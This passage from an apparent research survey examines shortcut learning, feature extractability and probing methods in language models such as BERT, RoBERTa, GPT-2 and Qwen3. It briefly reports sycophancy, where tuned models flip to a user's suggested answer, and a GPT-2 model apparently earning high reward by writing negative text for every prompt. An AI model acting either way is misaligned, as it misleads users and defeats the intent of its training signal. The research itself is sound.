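| Labels 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| Labels 101–200 | 100 examples | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| Labels 201–400 | 200 examples | 200 × 0.25 = 50 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 |
| Labels 401–1,000 | 400 examples | 600 × 0.1 = 60 | 600 × 0.1 = 60 |
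| **Total** | | **260 bits, C = 3.8** | **370 bits, C = 2.7** |

The final probe predicts both features equally well, so its accuracy would probably not distinguish them. The code length distinguishes them because it also reflects how hard each feature is to learn.

Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo, an older recurrent language model, to predict each word's part of speech and also a tag they had assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. At layer 0, the input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but compression was higher for the real tags (29.5) than for the random ones (16.9).

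### How many counterexamples a model needs

Lovering and colleagues measured relative extractability as the ratio $\text{MDL}(s)/\text{MDL}(t)$, where $s$ is the shortcut's cue and $t$ is the core feature. A ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract. Their training sets contained examples with both features, examples with neither, and a varying share of counterexamples with only the cue.

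They began with artificial data and a small recurrent network trained from scratch. Each of the 200,000 inputs was a sequence of ten numbers, and the cue was always the presence of the number 2. The core feature varied in difficulty:

| Core feature | MDL of core feature (thousand bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.002 |
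| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The uniform code, which involves no learning, takes 200,000 bits for 200,000 binary labels, so the online code for the last two features is longer than the uniform code. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors on counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of the training data, or 200 sequences. When the core feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the shortcut.

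For the language tests, they fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs, each with a core feature and a cue. In one pair, the core feature was subject-verb agreement, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. Changing *wound* to *wounds* gives a counterexample, because the cue remains but the sentence is now ungrammatical. Other core features involved sentences with a missing object, or words such as *any* and *ever*, which usually need a negation. Other cues included sentence length, tense and particular words.

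Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, and counterexamples made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of it. For every pair, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest of these rates at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99, then correlated that rate with extractability across the pairs (Spearman's ρ, which compares rankings):

| Model | Ratio | Core feature's MDL alone | Cue's MDL alone |
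|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

Every model tended to need fewer counterexamples when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the cue. For some pairs with a high ratio, the models needed none, and followed the core feature even though the cue predicted the training label perfectly. All four pretrained transformers eventually solved all 20 pairs, while the recurrent network solved 11. T5 generally needed more counterexamples than the other transformers, perhaps because a new classification head replaced its pretrained text output. In RoBERTa, the cue's MDL alone predicts the required rate of counterexamples about as well as the ratio does, so the differences between tasks seem to come mostly from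 how easy the cue was to extract.

These correlations are good evidence for the hypothesis, but they come from 20 related tasks, and Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. The language tests also can't detect whether a model has learned to answer "grammatical" only when both the cue and the core feature are present. That rule fits every training example, and it would also get a perfect score on the test sets, which contain the same three kinds of example. Ruling it out requires examples with the core feature and no cue, which are hard to write for these language tasks. The artificial test data did include such examples, and errors on them also fell quickly to zero when the core feature was the presence of a 1.

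### What more pretraining changes

If a model's choice of feature depends on how easily it can extract each one after pretraining, changing the pretraining should change which feature it adopts. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this by pretraining twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The study compared these models with the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining data it estimated at about 30 billion words.

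The MSGS test set has 20 ambiguous tasks. Each pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features, and the two always agree in the training data. For example, a model might learn that sentences in one class have a main verb ending in *-ing*, or that they contain the word *the*. In the test sentences, the two features disagree. The score is the correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic labels, from +1 for a model that always follows the linguistic feature to −1 for one that always follows the surface feature.

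Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, and even it often chose the surface one. The others mostly chose surface features. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples, and found that more pretraining reduced the number needed:

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature took over |
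|---|---|
| 1 million | did not fully take over at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already under way at 0% |

These counterexamples and the test sentences both included cases with the cue but not the core feature, and cases with the core feature but not the cue. A model that required both features would therefore have failed, so this test is stricter than the language tasks of Lovering and colleagues. The choice between features also depended on which surface feature was used. Most models ignored sentence length even with no counterexamples, but they strongly preferred title case.

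Nearly all the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that predicted the label, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the linguistic features. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent linguistic features early in pretraining and learns to prefer them much later. There is a simpler explanation under the two-factor account. A model can reach near-perfect accuracy on a feature quickly or slowly, as the invented features above show, so the linguistic features may have kept getting easier to extract long after accuracy had stopped rising. Measuring MDL at each amount of pretraining would help decide between these explanations.

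### Rewards instead of labels

Many language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which they generate text and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the experiment in that setting. GPT-2 continued the opening of a film review, and a separate sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations if the prompt contained the core feature and negative ones if it did not.

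The features were marks at the start of the prompt. In one task, the core feature was a score of at least 6 out of 10, and the cue was the word *review* after the score. In the hardest task, the core feature was an even number of spaces among the first 11 tokens, and the cue was a leading dash.

| Core feature | Cue | Ratio | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Leading dash | 0.19 | 50% |
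| Score of 6 or more | The word *review* | 0.57 | 5% |
| *Film* instead of *movie* | The word *a* | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign (after the hash sign when both occur) | Hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign (before the hash sign when both occur) | Hash sign | 1.58 | none |
| Leading dash | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |

The order fits the hypothesis, although the margins of error for the score and film tasks' ratios overlap. The 50% figure is less convincing. Prompts with only the cue call for negative text, so a model can earn a high reward on them by writing negative text for every prompt. This probably happened in the space-counting task, because the reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply when counterexamples were very common.

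Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts with the core feature and no cue. More counterexamples led to higher rewards on these prompts in the score task, but not in most of the other tasks. In those tasks, GPT-2 may have learned a separate response to each kind of training prompt, or a rule that required both features. Avoiding errors on counterexamples therefore does not prove that a model has adopted the core feature.

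### When probes and fine-tuning favour different features

More recent experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, complicate the link between probing and adoption. The researchers tested 37 features of text against each other in 663 pairs. The features included language, capital letters, planted words, flattery and false claims. For one pair, every training text was either Spanish code or English prose. When the fine-tuned model was then given Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

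In most cases, a single strength score per feature predicted which of two competing features the model adopted. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores gives the expected margin in log-odds. Scores fitted to the other pairs predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for linear probes trained on the frozen model's text-averaged activations.

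But the two methods differed on how strong each feature was. Their rankings of the features correlated at 0.63, and their margins across pairs at 0.52. Short planted strings, for example, were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the averaged activations would suggest. The work is exploratory. An automated system ran most of the experiments, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the lead researcher thought that at least one conclusion was probably wrong.

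If probes predict fine-tuning so imperfectly here, why did they do well for Lovering and colleagues? The two setups differ in almost every respect:

| | Lovering and colleagues | Qwen3 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What probe training changes | All the model's weights | Only a linear classifier on frozen activations |
| What the probe learns | One feature at a time | Two features that always agree |
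| What the probe result is | Bits needed to encode the labels | Which feature the probe follows when they disagree |
| Counterexamples in fine-tuning | 0% to 50% | None in the main contests |

The most important difference, in the first row, is that Lovering and colleagues computed MDL without freezing any parameters, so their "probe" is a series of short fine-tuning runs on a single feature. It measures how fast the model learns the feature when all its weights can change, which is a better guide to fine-tuning than a linear probe on fixed activations. Their result does not show that a probe on a frozen model would predict feature adoption equally well.

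Probe results also depend on which tokens and which layer the probe reads. Averaging over a long text dilutes the effect of a single planted word, but attention can carry that effect to the last token, where the model gives its answer. In three other models, feature strengths from probes at the last token correlated at 0.86 to 0.89 with Qwen3-1.7B's fine-tuning strengths, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for averaged probes. Much of the disagreement between probing and fine-tuning therefore seems to come from averaging. Most features kept their rank from layer to layer, but the language of the text was a strong feature in early and late layers and much weaker in the middle ones.

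The findings on counterexamples mostly agree. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the fine-tuned model also handled the other combination correctly in 69% of pairs. It consistently failed when the gap in strength was very large, much as Lovering and colleagues would predict. The number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. The earlier experiments could not separate the two because their training sets had a fixed initial size, so a higher share always meant more counterexamples.

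The two-factor account does not easily explain two results. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted the fine-tuned model towards that feature, but barely shifted the averaged probe. The prompt may make the feature easier to extract at the last token, which would mean extractability depends on the instructions as well as on pretraining. The direction of the pairing also mattered in some cases. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, but learned confidence when the moods were swapped. The features were the same and the correlation was perfect both times, so a fixed strength for each feature cannot explain the reversal. The researchers found no rule for when it occurs.

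## Probing fine-tuned models layer by layer

Two models can give the same answers even if fine-tuning changed different layers in each, so locating a shortcut requires examining their representations. Early studies of this kind examined more generally how much fine-tuning changes each layer of BERT.

### How much each layer changes

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT-base (12 layers) before and after fine-tuning on MNLI, question answering and dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between words). The researchers ran the same 5,000 tokens through both models. At each layer they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens, about 12.5 million values per model, and correlated the two sets of values. A correlation of 1 means fine-tuning left the similarities between tokens intact, even if it rotated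 the whole embedding space.

On Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning hardly changed the representations in the layers near the input. The MNLI model changed least, and its second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84 with pretrained BERT. The question-answering model began to diverge from pretrained BERT after layer 7, and the parser around layer 4 or 5. The MNLI and question-answering models changed more on inputs like their training data than on Wikipedia, so a comparison on general text understates the change on the inputs where a shortcut matters most.

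*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) measured the distances between groups of examples with different labels. The tasks covered grammar, prepositions and question types, but not NLI. Fine-tuning moved the groups much further in the upper layers of BERT-base than in the lower layers, and pushed them apart even when a linear classifier could already separate them, but the pattern of distances stayed similar to the pretrained one, with correlations above 0.5. Fine-tuning can also make a property harder to decode. After the model was fine-tuned on part-of-speech tagging, which puts all prepositions into one class, the score of a probe for preposition function fell from 87.8% to 83.2%.

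*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their similarity to the pretrained model declines gradually with depth, then drops sharply in the final layers. But the amount of change depends on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that activations before and after fine-tuning had very high cosine similarity, but differed substantially when a sparse autoencoder rewrote each one as a combination of a few learned features.

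A layer that changes little during fine-tuning can still strongly affect performance. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) restored the pretrained weights of four layers at a time in fine-tuned 32-layer models. Restoring layers 0–3 cut the score to below 22 for four of five training sets, but restoring any block between layers 4 and 27 left it between 53 and 60. These general profiles therefore can't locate a shortcut. For example, fine-tuning on MNLI would probably push entailments and non-entailments apart in the upper layers whether the model separated them by meaning or by word overlap.

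### Word overlap in BERT-large

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux looked for the overlap shortcut itself. They fine-tuned five copies of BERT-large (24 layers) on 25, 100, 1,000, 8,000 and 16,000 MNLI pairs, using only entailments and contradictions, and a sixth on 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS pairs. They then trained logistic-regression probes on the CLS vector to predict the correct label. Their measure of reliance on overlap and the two narrower rules was the *probe gap*, the probe's MNLI score minus its HANS score. The robustness gap instead compares the model's own answers.

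At layer 23, the supervised probe gave these results:

| Fine-tuning data | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| 25 MNLI pairs | 0.59 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 100 MNLI pairs | 0.58 | 0.68 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 MNLI pairs | 0.71 | 0.70 | +0.01 |
| 8,000 MNLI pairs | 0.73 | 0.58 | +0.15 |
| 16,000 MNLI pairs | 0.86 | 0.72 | +0.14 |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS pairs | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00 |

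Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the pretrained model does not use these shortcuts, but starts to when fine-tuned on more than 1,000 examples and relies on them more as the data grows. They found the same slight advantage for HANS in pretrained DeBERTa, a later model with more informative representations (0.68 on MNLI and 0.70 on HANS).

The first conclusion is plausible, since pretraining doesn't teach a model to answer "entailment" when overlap is high, but the pretrained model could still represent overlap. The fine-tuned models also differed in the number of weight updates as well as the amount of data. They all trained for five passes over their data in batches of eight, which meant about 20 updates on the smallest set and 10,000 on the largest. Longer training on 1,000 pairs might also have produced a gap.

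### A probe without labels

A supervised probe might learn the task from its own training examples instead of finding an answer already present in the representation. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux therefore also used contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each sentence pair, they wrote one version that answers "yes" to whether the hypothesis follows and one that answers "no". A linear probe gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

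$$\left(p^+ - (1-p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain predictions, because a probe that gave 0.5 to both versions would satisfy the first term. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives 0.9 to both, the loss is 1.45. The standard method first subtracts the average "yes" vector from the "yes" group and the average "no" vector from the "no" group, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting which answer the text contains.

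At layer 23, CCS on MNLI stayed near chance after 25 or 100 fine-tuning pairs, then reached 0.69 after 1,000, 0.70 after 8,000 and 0.65 after 16,000. On HANS it never rose above 0.53 in these models. In the model trained on both datasets, CCS reached 0.84 on MNLI and 0.65 on HANS, so a gap of 0.19 remained even though the supervised probe gap had closed.

CCS scores varied widely between runs. The 0.65 for 16,000 pairs is the average of five runs that scored 0.76, 0.54, 0.88, 0.52 and 0.55. CCS either found a direction that matched the label or missed it almost completely. When Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux averaged the vectors of all tokens instead of using the CLS vector, CCS scored 0.50 on MNLI for both of the larger training sets, although the supervised probe did as well as before.

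CCS also cannot distinguish truth from other properties that divide the examples consistently. Suppose a probe gives "yes" a high probability when overlap is high and "no" a high probability when overlap is low. Its answers are consistent and confident, so its loss is close to zero. On MNLI, this probe would often agree with the correct label. On HANS, overlap is always high, so the probe could not use it to separate the pairs. High CCS scores on MNLI and chance scores on HANS could therefore result from CCS finding overlap or some other cue that works only on MNLI.

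### What the scores by layer can show

For the two largest MNLI training sets, the supervised probe gave these accuracies by layer:

| Layer (of 24) | 8,000 pairs: MNLI / HANS | Probe gap | 16,000 pairs: MNLI / HANS | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 / 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.50 / 0.54 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.51 / 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.50 / 0.56 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.54 / 0.55 | −0.01 | 0.57 / 0.55 | +0.02 |
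| 15 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.57 | +0.04 |
| 19 | 0.61 / 0.55 | +0.06 | 0.61 / 0.57 | +0.04 |
| 20 | 0.68 / 0.51 | +0.17 | 0.77 / 0.53 | +0.24 |
| 21 | 0.76 / 0.59 | +0.17 | 0.84 / 0.57 | +0.27 |
| 22 | 0.80 / 0.61 | +0.19 | 0.85 / 0.69 | +0.16 |
| 23 | 0.73 / 0.58 | +0.15 | 0.86 / 0.72 | +0.14 |
| 24 | 0.80 / 0.64 | +0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | +0.18 |

Through layer 19, every score is about 0.6 or lower, and HANS accuracy is higher than MNLI accuracy in nearly all of the first ten layers. MNLI accuracy then climbs steeply while HANS accuracy rises much less, so MNLI accuracy exceeds HANS accuracy by the most in the last five layers. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux infer that layers close to the output contribute most to the shortcut.

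These scores don't establish that early layers lack the overlap cue, because the probes predict the NLI label. Before layer 20, a probe can barely decode that label from the CLS vector, so both scores are near 0.5 and can't be far apart. An early layer could encode the exact number of shared words and still show no gap, because overlap has no relation to the label in HANS and only an imperfect one in MNLI. Testing for the cue would require a probe trained to predict overlap.

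Probing only the CLS vector may also miss information held at other positions. At layer 23 of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 pairs, a probe on the last token predicted MNLI labels with 84% accuracy, compared with 73% for CLS. The label could also be easier to decode from other positions in earlier layers. The model might compare the two sentences early and keep the result at the word positions until attention moves it to CLS.

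The jump at layer 20 shows where the label becomes available in one fine-tuned 24-layer model. It doesn't show that NLI needs twenty layers of processing, and other networks may do the same processing in much earlier layers. When Merchant and colleagues cut off the upper part of BERT-base and fine-tuned the rest, three to six layers were enough to come close to the full model's performance on MNLI.

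The table also complicates the claim that reliance grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. Between 8,000 and 16,000 pairs, the gap grows from 0.17 to 0.27 at layer 21 but shrinks slightly at layers 22 and 23. The average over the last five layers rises from 0.17 to 0.20, a small increase that the main comparison of training sizes does not show because it measures only layer 23.

At layer 23, HANS accuracy falls from 0.70 at 1,000 pairs to 0.58 at 8,000, then recovers to 0.72 at 16,000. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux saw the drop in repeated experiments and could not fully explain it. Part of it seems specific to layer 23 of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 pairs, because MNLI accuracy is lower there too (0.73, against 0.80 in the layers on either side). Each accuracy is an average of five runs, which appear to repeat the probing but not the fine-tuning. Since BERT models fine-tuned on identical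 data can differ by over 60 points on some HANS pairs, a difference between two models may be unrelated to how much data they were fine-tuned on.

### Word overlap in larger language models

Word overlap affects the representations of pretrained models even without NLI training. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the similarity of two sentence representations depends on shared words instead of shared meaning. It uses sets of three sentences: an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$, and a distractor $q$ that reuses the anchor's words but changes its meaning. If the anchor is "The man is feeding the horse", the paraphrase might be "A guy gives his pony some hay" and the distractor "The horse is feeding the man".

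At each layer, they turned every sentence into a single vector, either by averaging its tokens or by taking the last one, and scaled it to length 1. A layer passes on a triplet if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

$$d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,q),\, d_\ell(p,q)\}.$$

The success rate is the share of triplets that pass. Random distances would give about one in three.

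Rizwan and colleagues applied this to pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and to two models trained specifically for sentence representations. With averaged tokens, the success rate of the Llama and Gemma models often dipped around the middle layers and then recovered. With last-token vectors, it usually stayed flat or improved slowly over the same layers. On the harder of two test sets, many distractors were still closer than the paraphrase in the upper layers. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions behaved similarly up to about the middle layers. After that, the success rate rose faster in the instruction-tuned versions, which fits the general finding that fine-tuning mostly changes later layers.

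The specialised models were nearly perfect on the easier test set, where the distractor mostly names a different entity. They did much worse when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as colour, or swapped the subject and object. BERT fails on the same kind of swap in HANS.

A separate linear probe predicted each token's identity from its vector. Its accuracy was very high in the first layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered before declining again near the output. Shared words therefore most often made sentences look alike in the same layers where individual words were hardest to decode. This means that difficulty decoding the exact words does not show that a layer represents meaning instead. Performance on text classification and retrieval dipped at similar depths.

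These results measure similarity between two sentences that the model processes separately. In NLI the model receives both sentences at once and can compare them through attention, so the layers need not match. The results still affect how to interpret the pretrained scores in BERT-large. Overlap can strongly affect a pretrained model's representations even if the model has no rule linking overlap to entailment. Fine-tuning would then only have to add that link.

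### Cues in prompts and social bias

A probe can predict whether the model will follow a cue, instead of predicting the correct answer. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, did this for seven kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer, distracting facts and misleading worked examples. They studied pretrained and alignment-tuned versions of models from five families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Alignment tuning is the fine-tuning that turns a language model into an assistant.

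Gupta and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. With the cue added, the model either *flipped* to the answer the cue pointed to or *resisted*. At each layer, the probe was the direction from the average resisted activation to the average flipped activation at the last token. They built the direction from all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a random flipped example lies further along the direction than a random resisted one, where 0.5 is chance level. With all layers combined, the tuned models' average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Scores for single layers peaked at 55% to 74% of the network's depth, or roughly layers 18 to 24 of a 32-layer model.

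Gupta and colleagues also probed pretrained models to test whether alignment tuning created this signal. These models rarely followed the cues, except for Qwen, whose pretrained version flipped more often than the tuned one. Pretrained Llama flipped 11 times, compared with about 5,950 for the tuned version. Because models that hardly ever flip provide too few examples to train a probe, Gupta and colleagues gave them the same prompts and used the tuned model's behaviour as the label. They then repeated the probe with the cue removed from every prompt, since the tuned model may flip on harder questions and the probe might be detecting difficulty.

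Outside the Qwen family, the cue raised the pretrained models' scores by only 0.01 to 0.09 over the control. Gupta and colleagues compare this with an advantage of 0.20 to 0.31 in the tuned models and conclude that tuning amplified the signal three- to fivefold. But they measured the tuned models' advantage against random directions rather than prompts without a cue, so it may partly reflect question difficulty. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, the uncorrected score rose only from 0.70 before tuning to 0.83 after. For five other cues, the average rose from 0.54 to 0.73. Tuning probably created most of the signal for those five, but pretrained models already carried some of it for explicit suggestions.

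Different methods locate gender in very different layers. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) used MDL probes to measure how easily a person's gender could be extracted from each layer's representation of a short biography, in BERT, RoBERTa and two other encoder families. Gender became harder to extract with depth until close to the end, where it was harder to extract than from a network with random weights. It then became easier, and was easiest in the final layer. The paper counts a layer as biased if gender is significantly easier to extract from it than from the same layer of the random network. That definition seems too broad, since a model needs to represent gender to work out whom "she" refers to.

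In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, gender information peaked much earlier. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that probes on averaged token vectors were most accurate at layer 5, where they predicted the gender associated with a message's signature 71.7% of the time and a gender-associated writing style 98.8% of the time. The style affected the model's outputs, but the names did not. Both probes scored at chance on the token embeddings, which is odd because the embeddings come directly from the words that make up the name and the style. The chance scores may reflect the probe settings instead of an absence of information.

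Methods other than probing disagree just as widely. *BiasEdit* (2025) traced the effect of activations in GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers, and linked gender bias to the MLPs in layers 0 to 5. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used an attribution method, which estimates each neuron's contribution to the output, and found most bias-related neurons in layers 31 and 32, at the top of the network. The papers studied different models, so part of the disagreement may reflect a real difference in where bias is located. But even within one model, gender may be easy to decode in one layer while the neurons that strongly affect the final answer are in another.

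### When the probe learns a shortcut

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn shortcuts from its own dataset. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) showed this for edge probing, in which a probe predicts a property of a word or phrase, such as its part of speech, from its vectors alone. The paper examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. In one part-of-speech dataset, memorising each word's training label was enough to classify 98% of the test items. A probe can do this whenever it can recognise the word, which is possible even if the network has random weights.

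Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the items that memorisation could solve. On that dataset, linear probes on pretrained BERT lost 15% of their accuracy, falling to 81.6%, while probes on a random-weight BERT lost 72%, falling to 17.4%. Probes on the random-weight BERT lost more in 11 of the 17 datasets. In most of the others, memorisation could solve few of the items.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a different check, the *control task*. They train the same kind of probe on the same inputs but with random labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on random labels must be memorising, so low selectivity warns that accuracy on the real task may also come from memorisation. Voita and Titov's layer-0 probe on ELMo had a selectivity of −2.6 points, meaning it did better on random tags than on real parts of speech.

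Control tasks do not detect every shortcut. If a probe predicts "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation, its selectivity will still be high, because random labels break the link between negation and contradiction. Filtering the test data can expose this shortcut, but only if the researcher already suspects it. Researchers can also balance the data from the start. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as *man* or *woman*, so the rest of the sentence can't reveal the group, although a probe can still succeed by recognising the word itself.

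Taking labels from the model's own behaviour can also leave some classes with few examples. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), probes predicted whether a model's answer followed a gender stereotype, went against it or stayed neutral. Accurate models rarely gave answers that followed or went against the stereotype, so the probes had few examples of either to learn from. With such data, a probe can look accurate by always predicting the most common class.

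These problems affect what Merchant and colleagues could conclude about fine-tuning. They found that edge probe scores fell by at most 2.2 points after fine-tuning on MNLI, and took this as evidence that BERT had kept its linguistic information. But a part-of-speech probe scored 88.5% using only BERT's context-free word embeddings, compared with 97.5% using the full model. Much of the part-of-speech score therefore depended on recognising words, and would remain even if the model got worse at using context.

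Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2022), in *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, tested this on question-answering models. At first, they also found no significant change in edge probing results after fine-tuning, even when they forced the models to learn wrong correlations. The expected changes appeared once they corrected for the bias in the probing data. A probe that shows no change after fine-tuning may therefore be insensitive to changes in the representation.

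The same concern applies to the probes on BERT-large. MNLI contains cues such as negation and overlap, so an MNLI probe can predict many labels without using the meaning of the sentences. Overlap doesn't help predict the labels in HANS, and this difference between the datasets could explain part of the gap between the two scores. It can't explain the whole gap, because the model fine-tuned on both datasets shows no supervised gap at layer 23 when probed with the same kinds of data.

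HANS has its own artifact, because all pairs generated from one template have the same label. A probe that detects the template, for instance from a passive verb or an opening *if*, can predict the label without using information about who did what. This could explain why HANS scores were slightly higher than MNLI scores in the early layers. It also weakens the argument that the 0.72 on HANS after 16,000 MNLI pairs shows that the model encodes information about entailment but fails to use it. Training the probe on some templates and testing it on others would show how much of that score depends on template detection.

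## Whether information found by a probe is used

A network can represent a property that has no effect on its answers, simply because the property was in the input and training gave no reason to discard it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this with versions of MNLI in which a chosen property could not help predict the label. In one version, the main verb of every premise and hypothesis is in the past tense, so tense carries no information about the label. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on equally large samples of ordinary MNLI, then probed both groups for tense.

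The probes did about equally well after either kind of training. With one recurrent encoder, they recovered tense 82.8% of the time after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training, where chance is 50%. Most of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the same encoder was trained on all of MNLI, starting from random embeddings instead of pretrained ones lowered the score from 82.5% to 61.4%.

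Tense never varied in the past-tense data, so training had no opportunity to remove it. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where the task was to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. Probes could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller encoders. None of these encoders were transformers, but this result is at least as likely in a transformer, because its layers only add to the residual stream.

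### Removing a property and measuring the damage

If a model does use a property, removing it from the representation should make the model worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built a test on this idea, using a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier with weights $W$ to predict the property from the representations.
2. Project every representation onto the nullspace of $W$, the set of vectors $h$ with $Wh = 0$, so that this classifier has nothing left to use.
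3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common class.

The rest of the model then runs on the projected representations. Because any damage to a representation can hurt performance, a control run removes the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT-base. The model had to predict each word while that word was visible in the input, and before any removal it was right 94% of the time.

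| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could easily find the start of a phrase, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with how much removal hurt performance. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase result alone shows that a model may not use a decodable property at a given layer.

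The layer where a probe detects a property most accurately can also differ from the layer where removing that property does the most damage. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from each of BERT's 12 layers in turn. When the input words were visible, a probe was over 80% accurate at every layer, but removal did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered BERT's performance by 41 points. When the words were masked, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although the probe was accurate only towards the last layers.

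An early layer may be important even if removing information from it has little effect, because later layers can recover that information. When the input words were not masked, removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered later probe scores by only 6 to 13 points. The removal method, INLP, removes only what a linear classifier can find, and the researchers did not apply it to special tokens such as CLS, so later layers could still recover the information from what remained.

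INLP can also remove too much. It removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors to erase grammatical dependency labels. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that removing random directions, the method's control, did more damage than INLP in two of them. Those two runs therefore give no evidence that BERT uses the property.

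They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. With either method, removing the information did more damage than the random control for all three properties.

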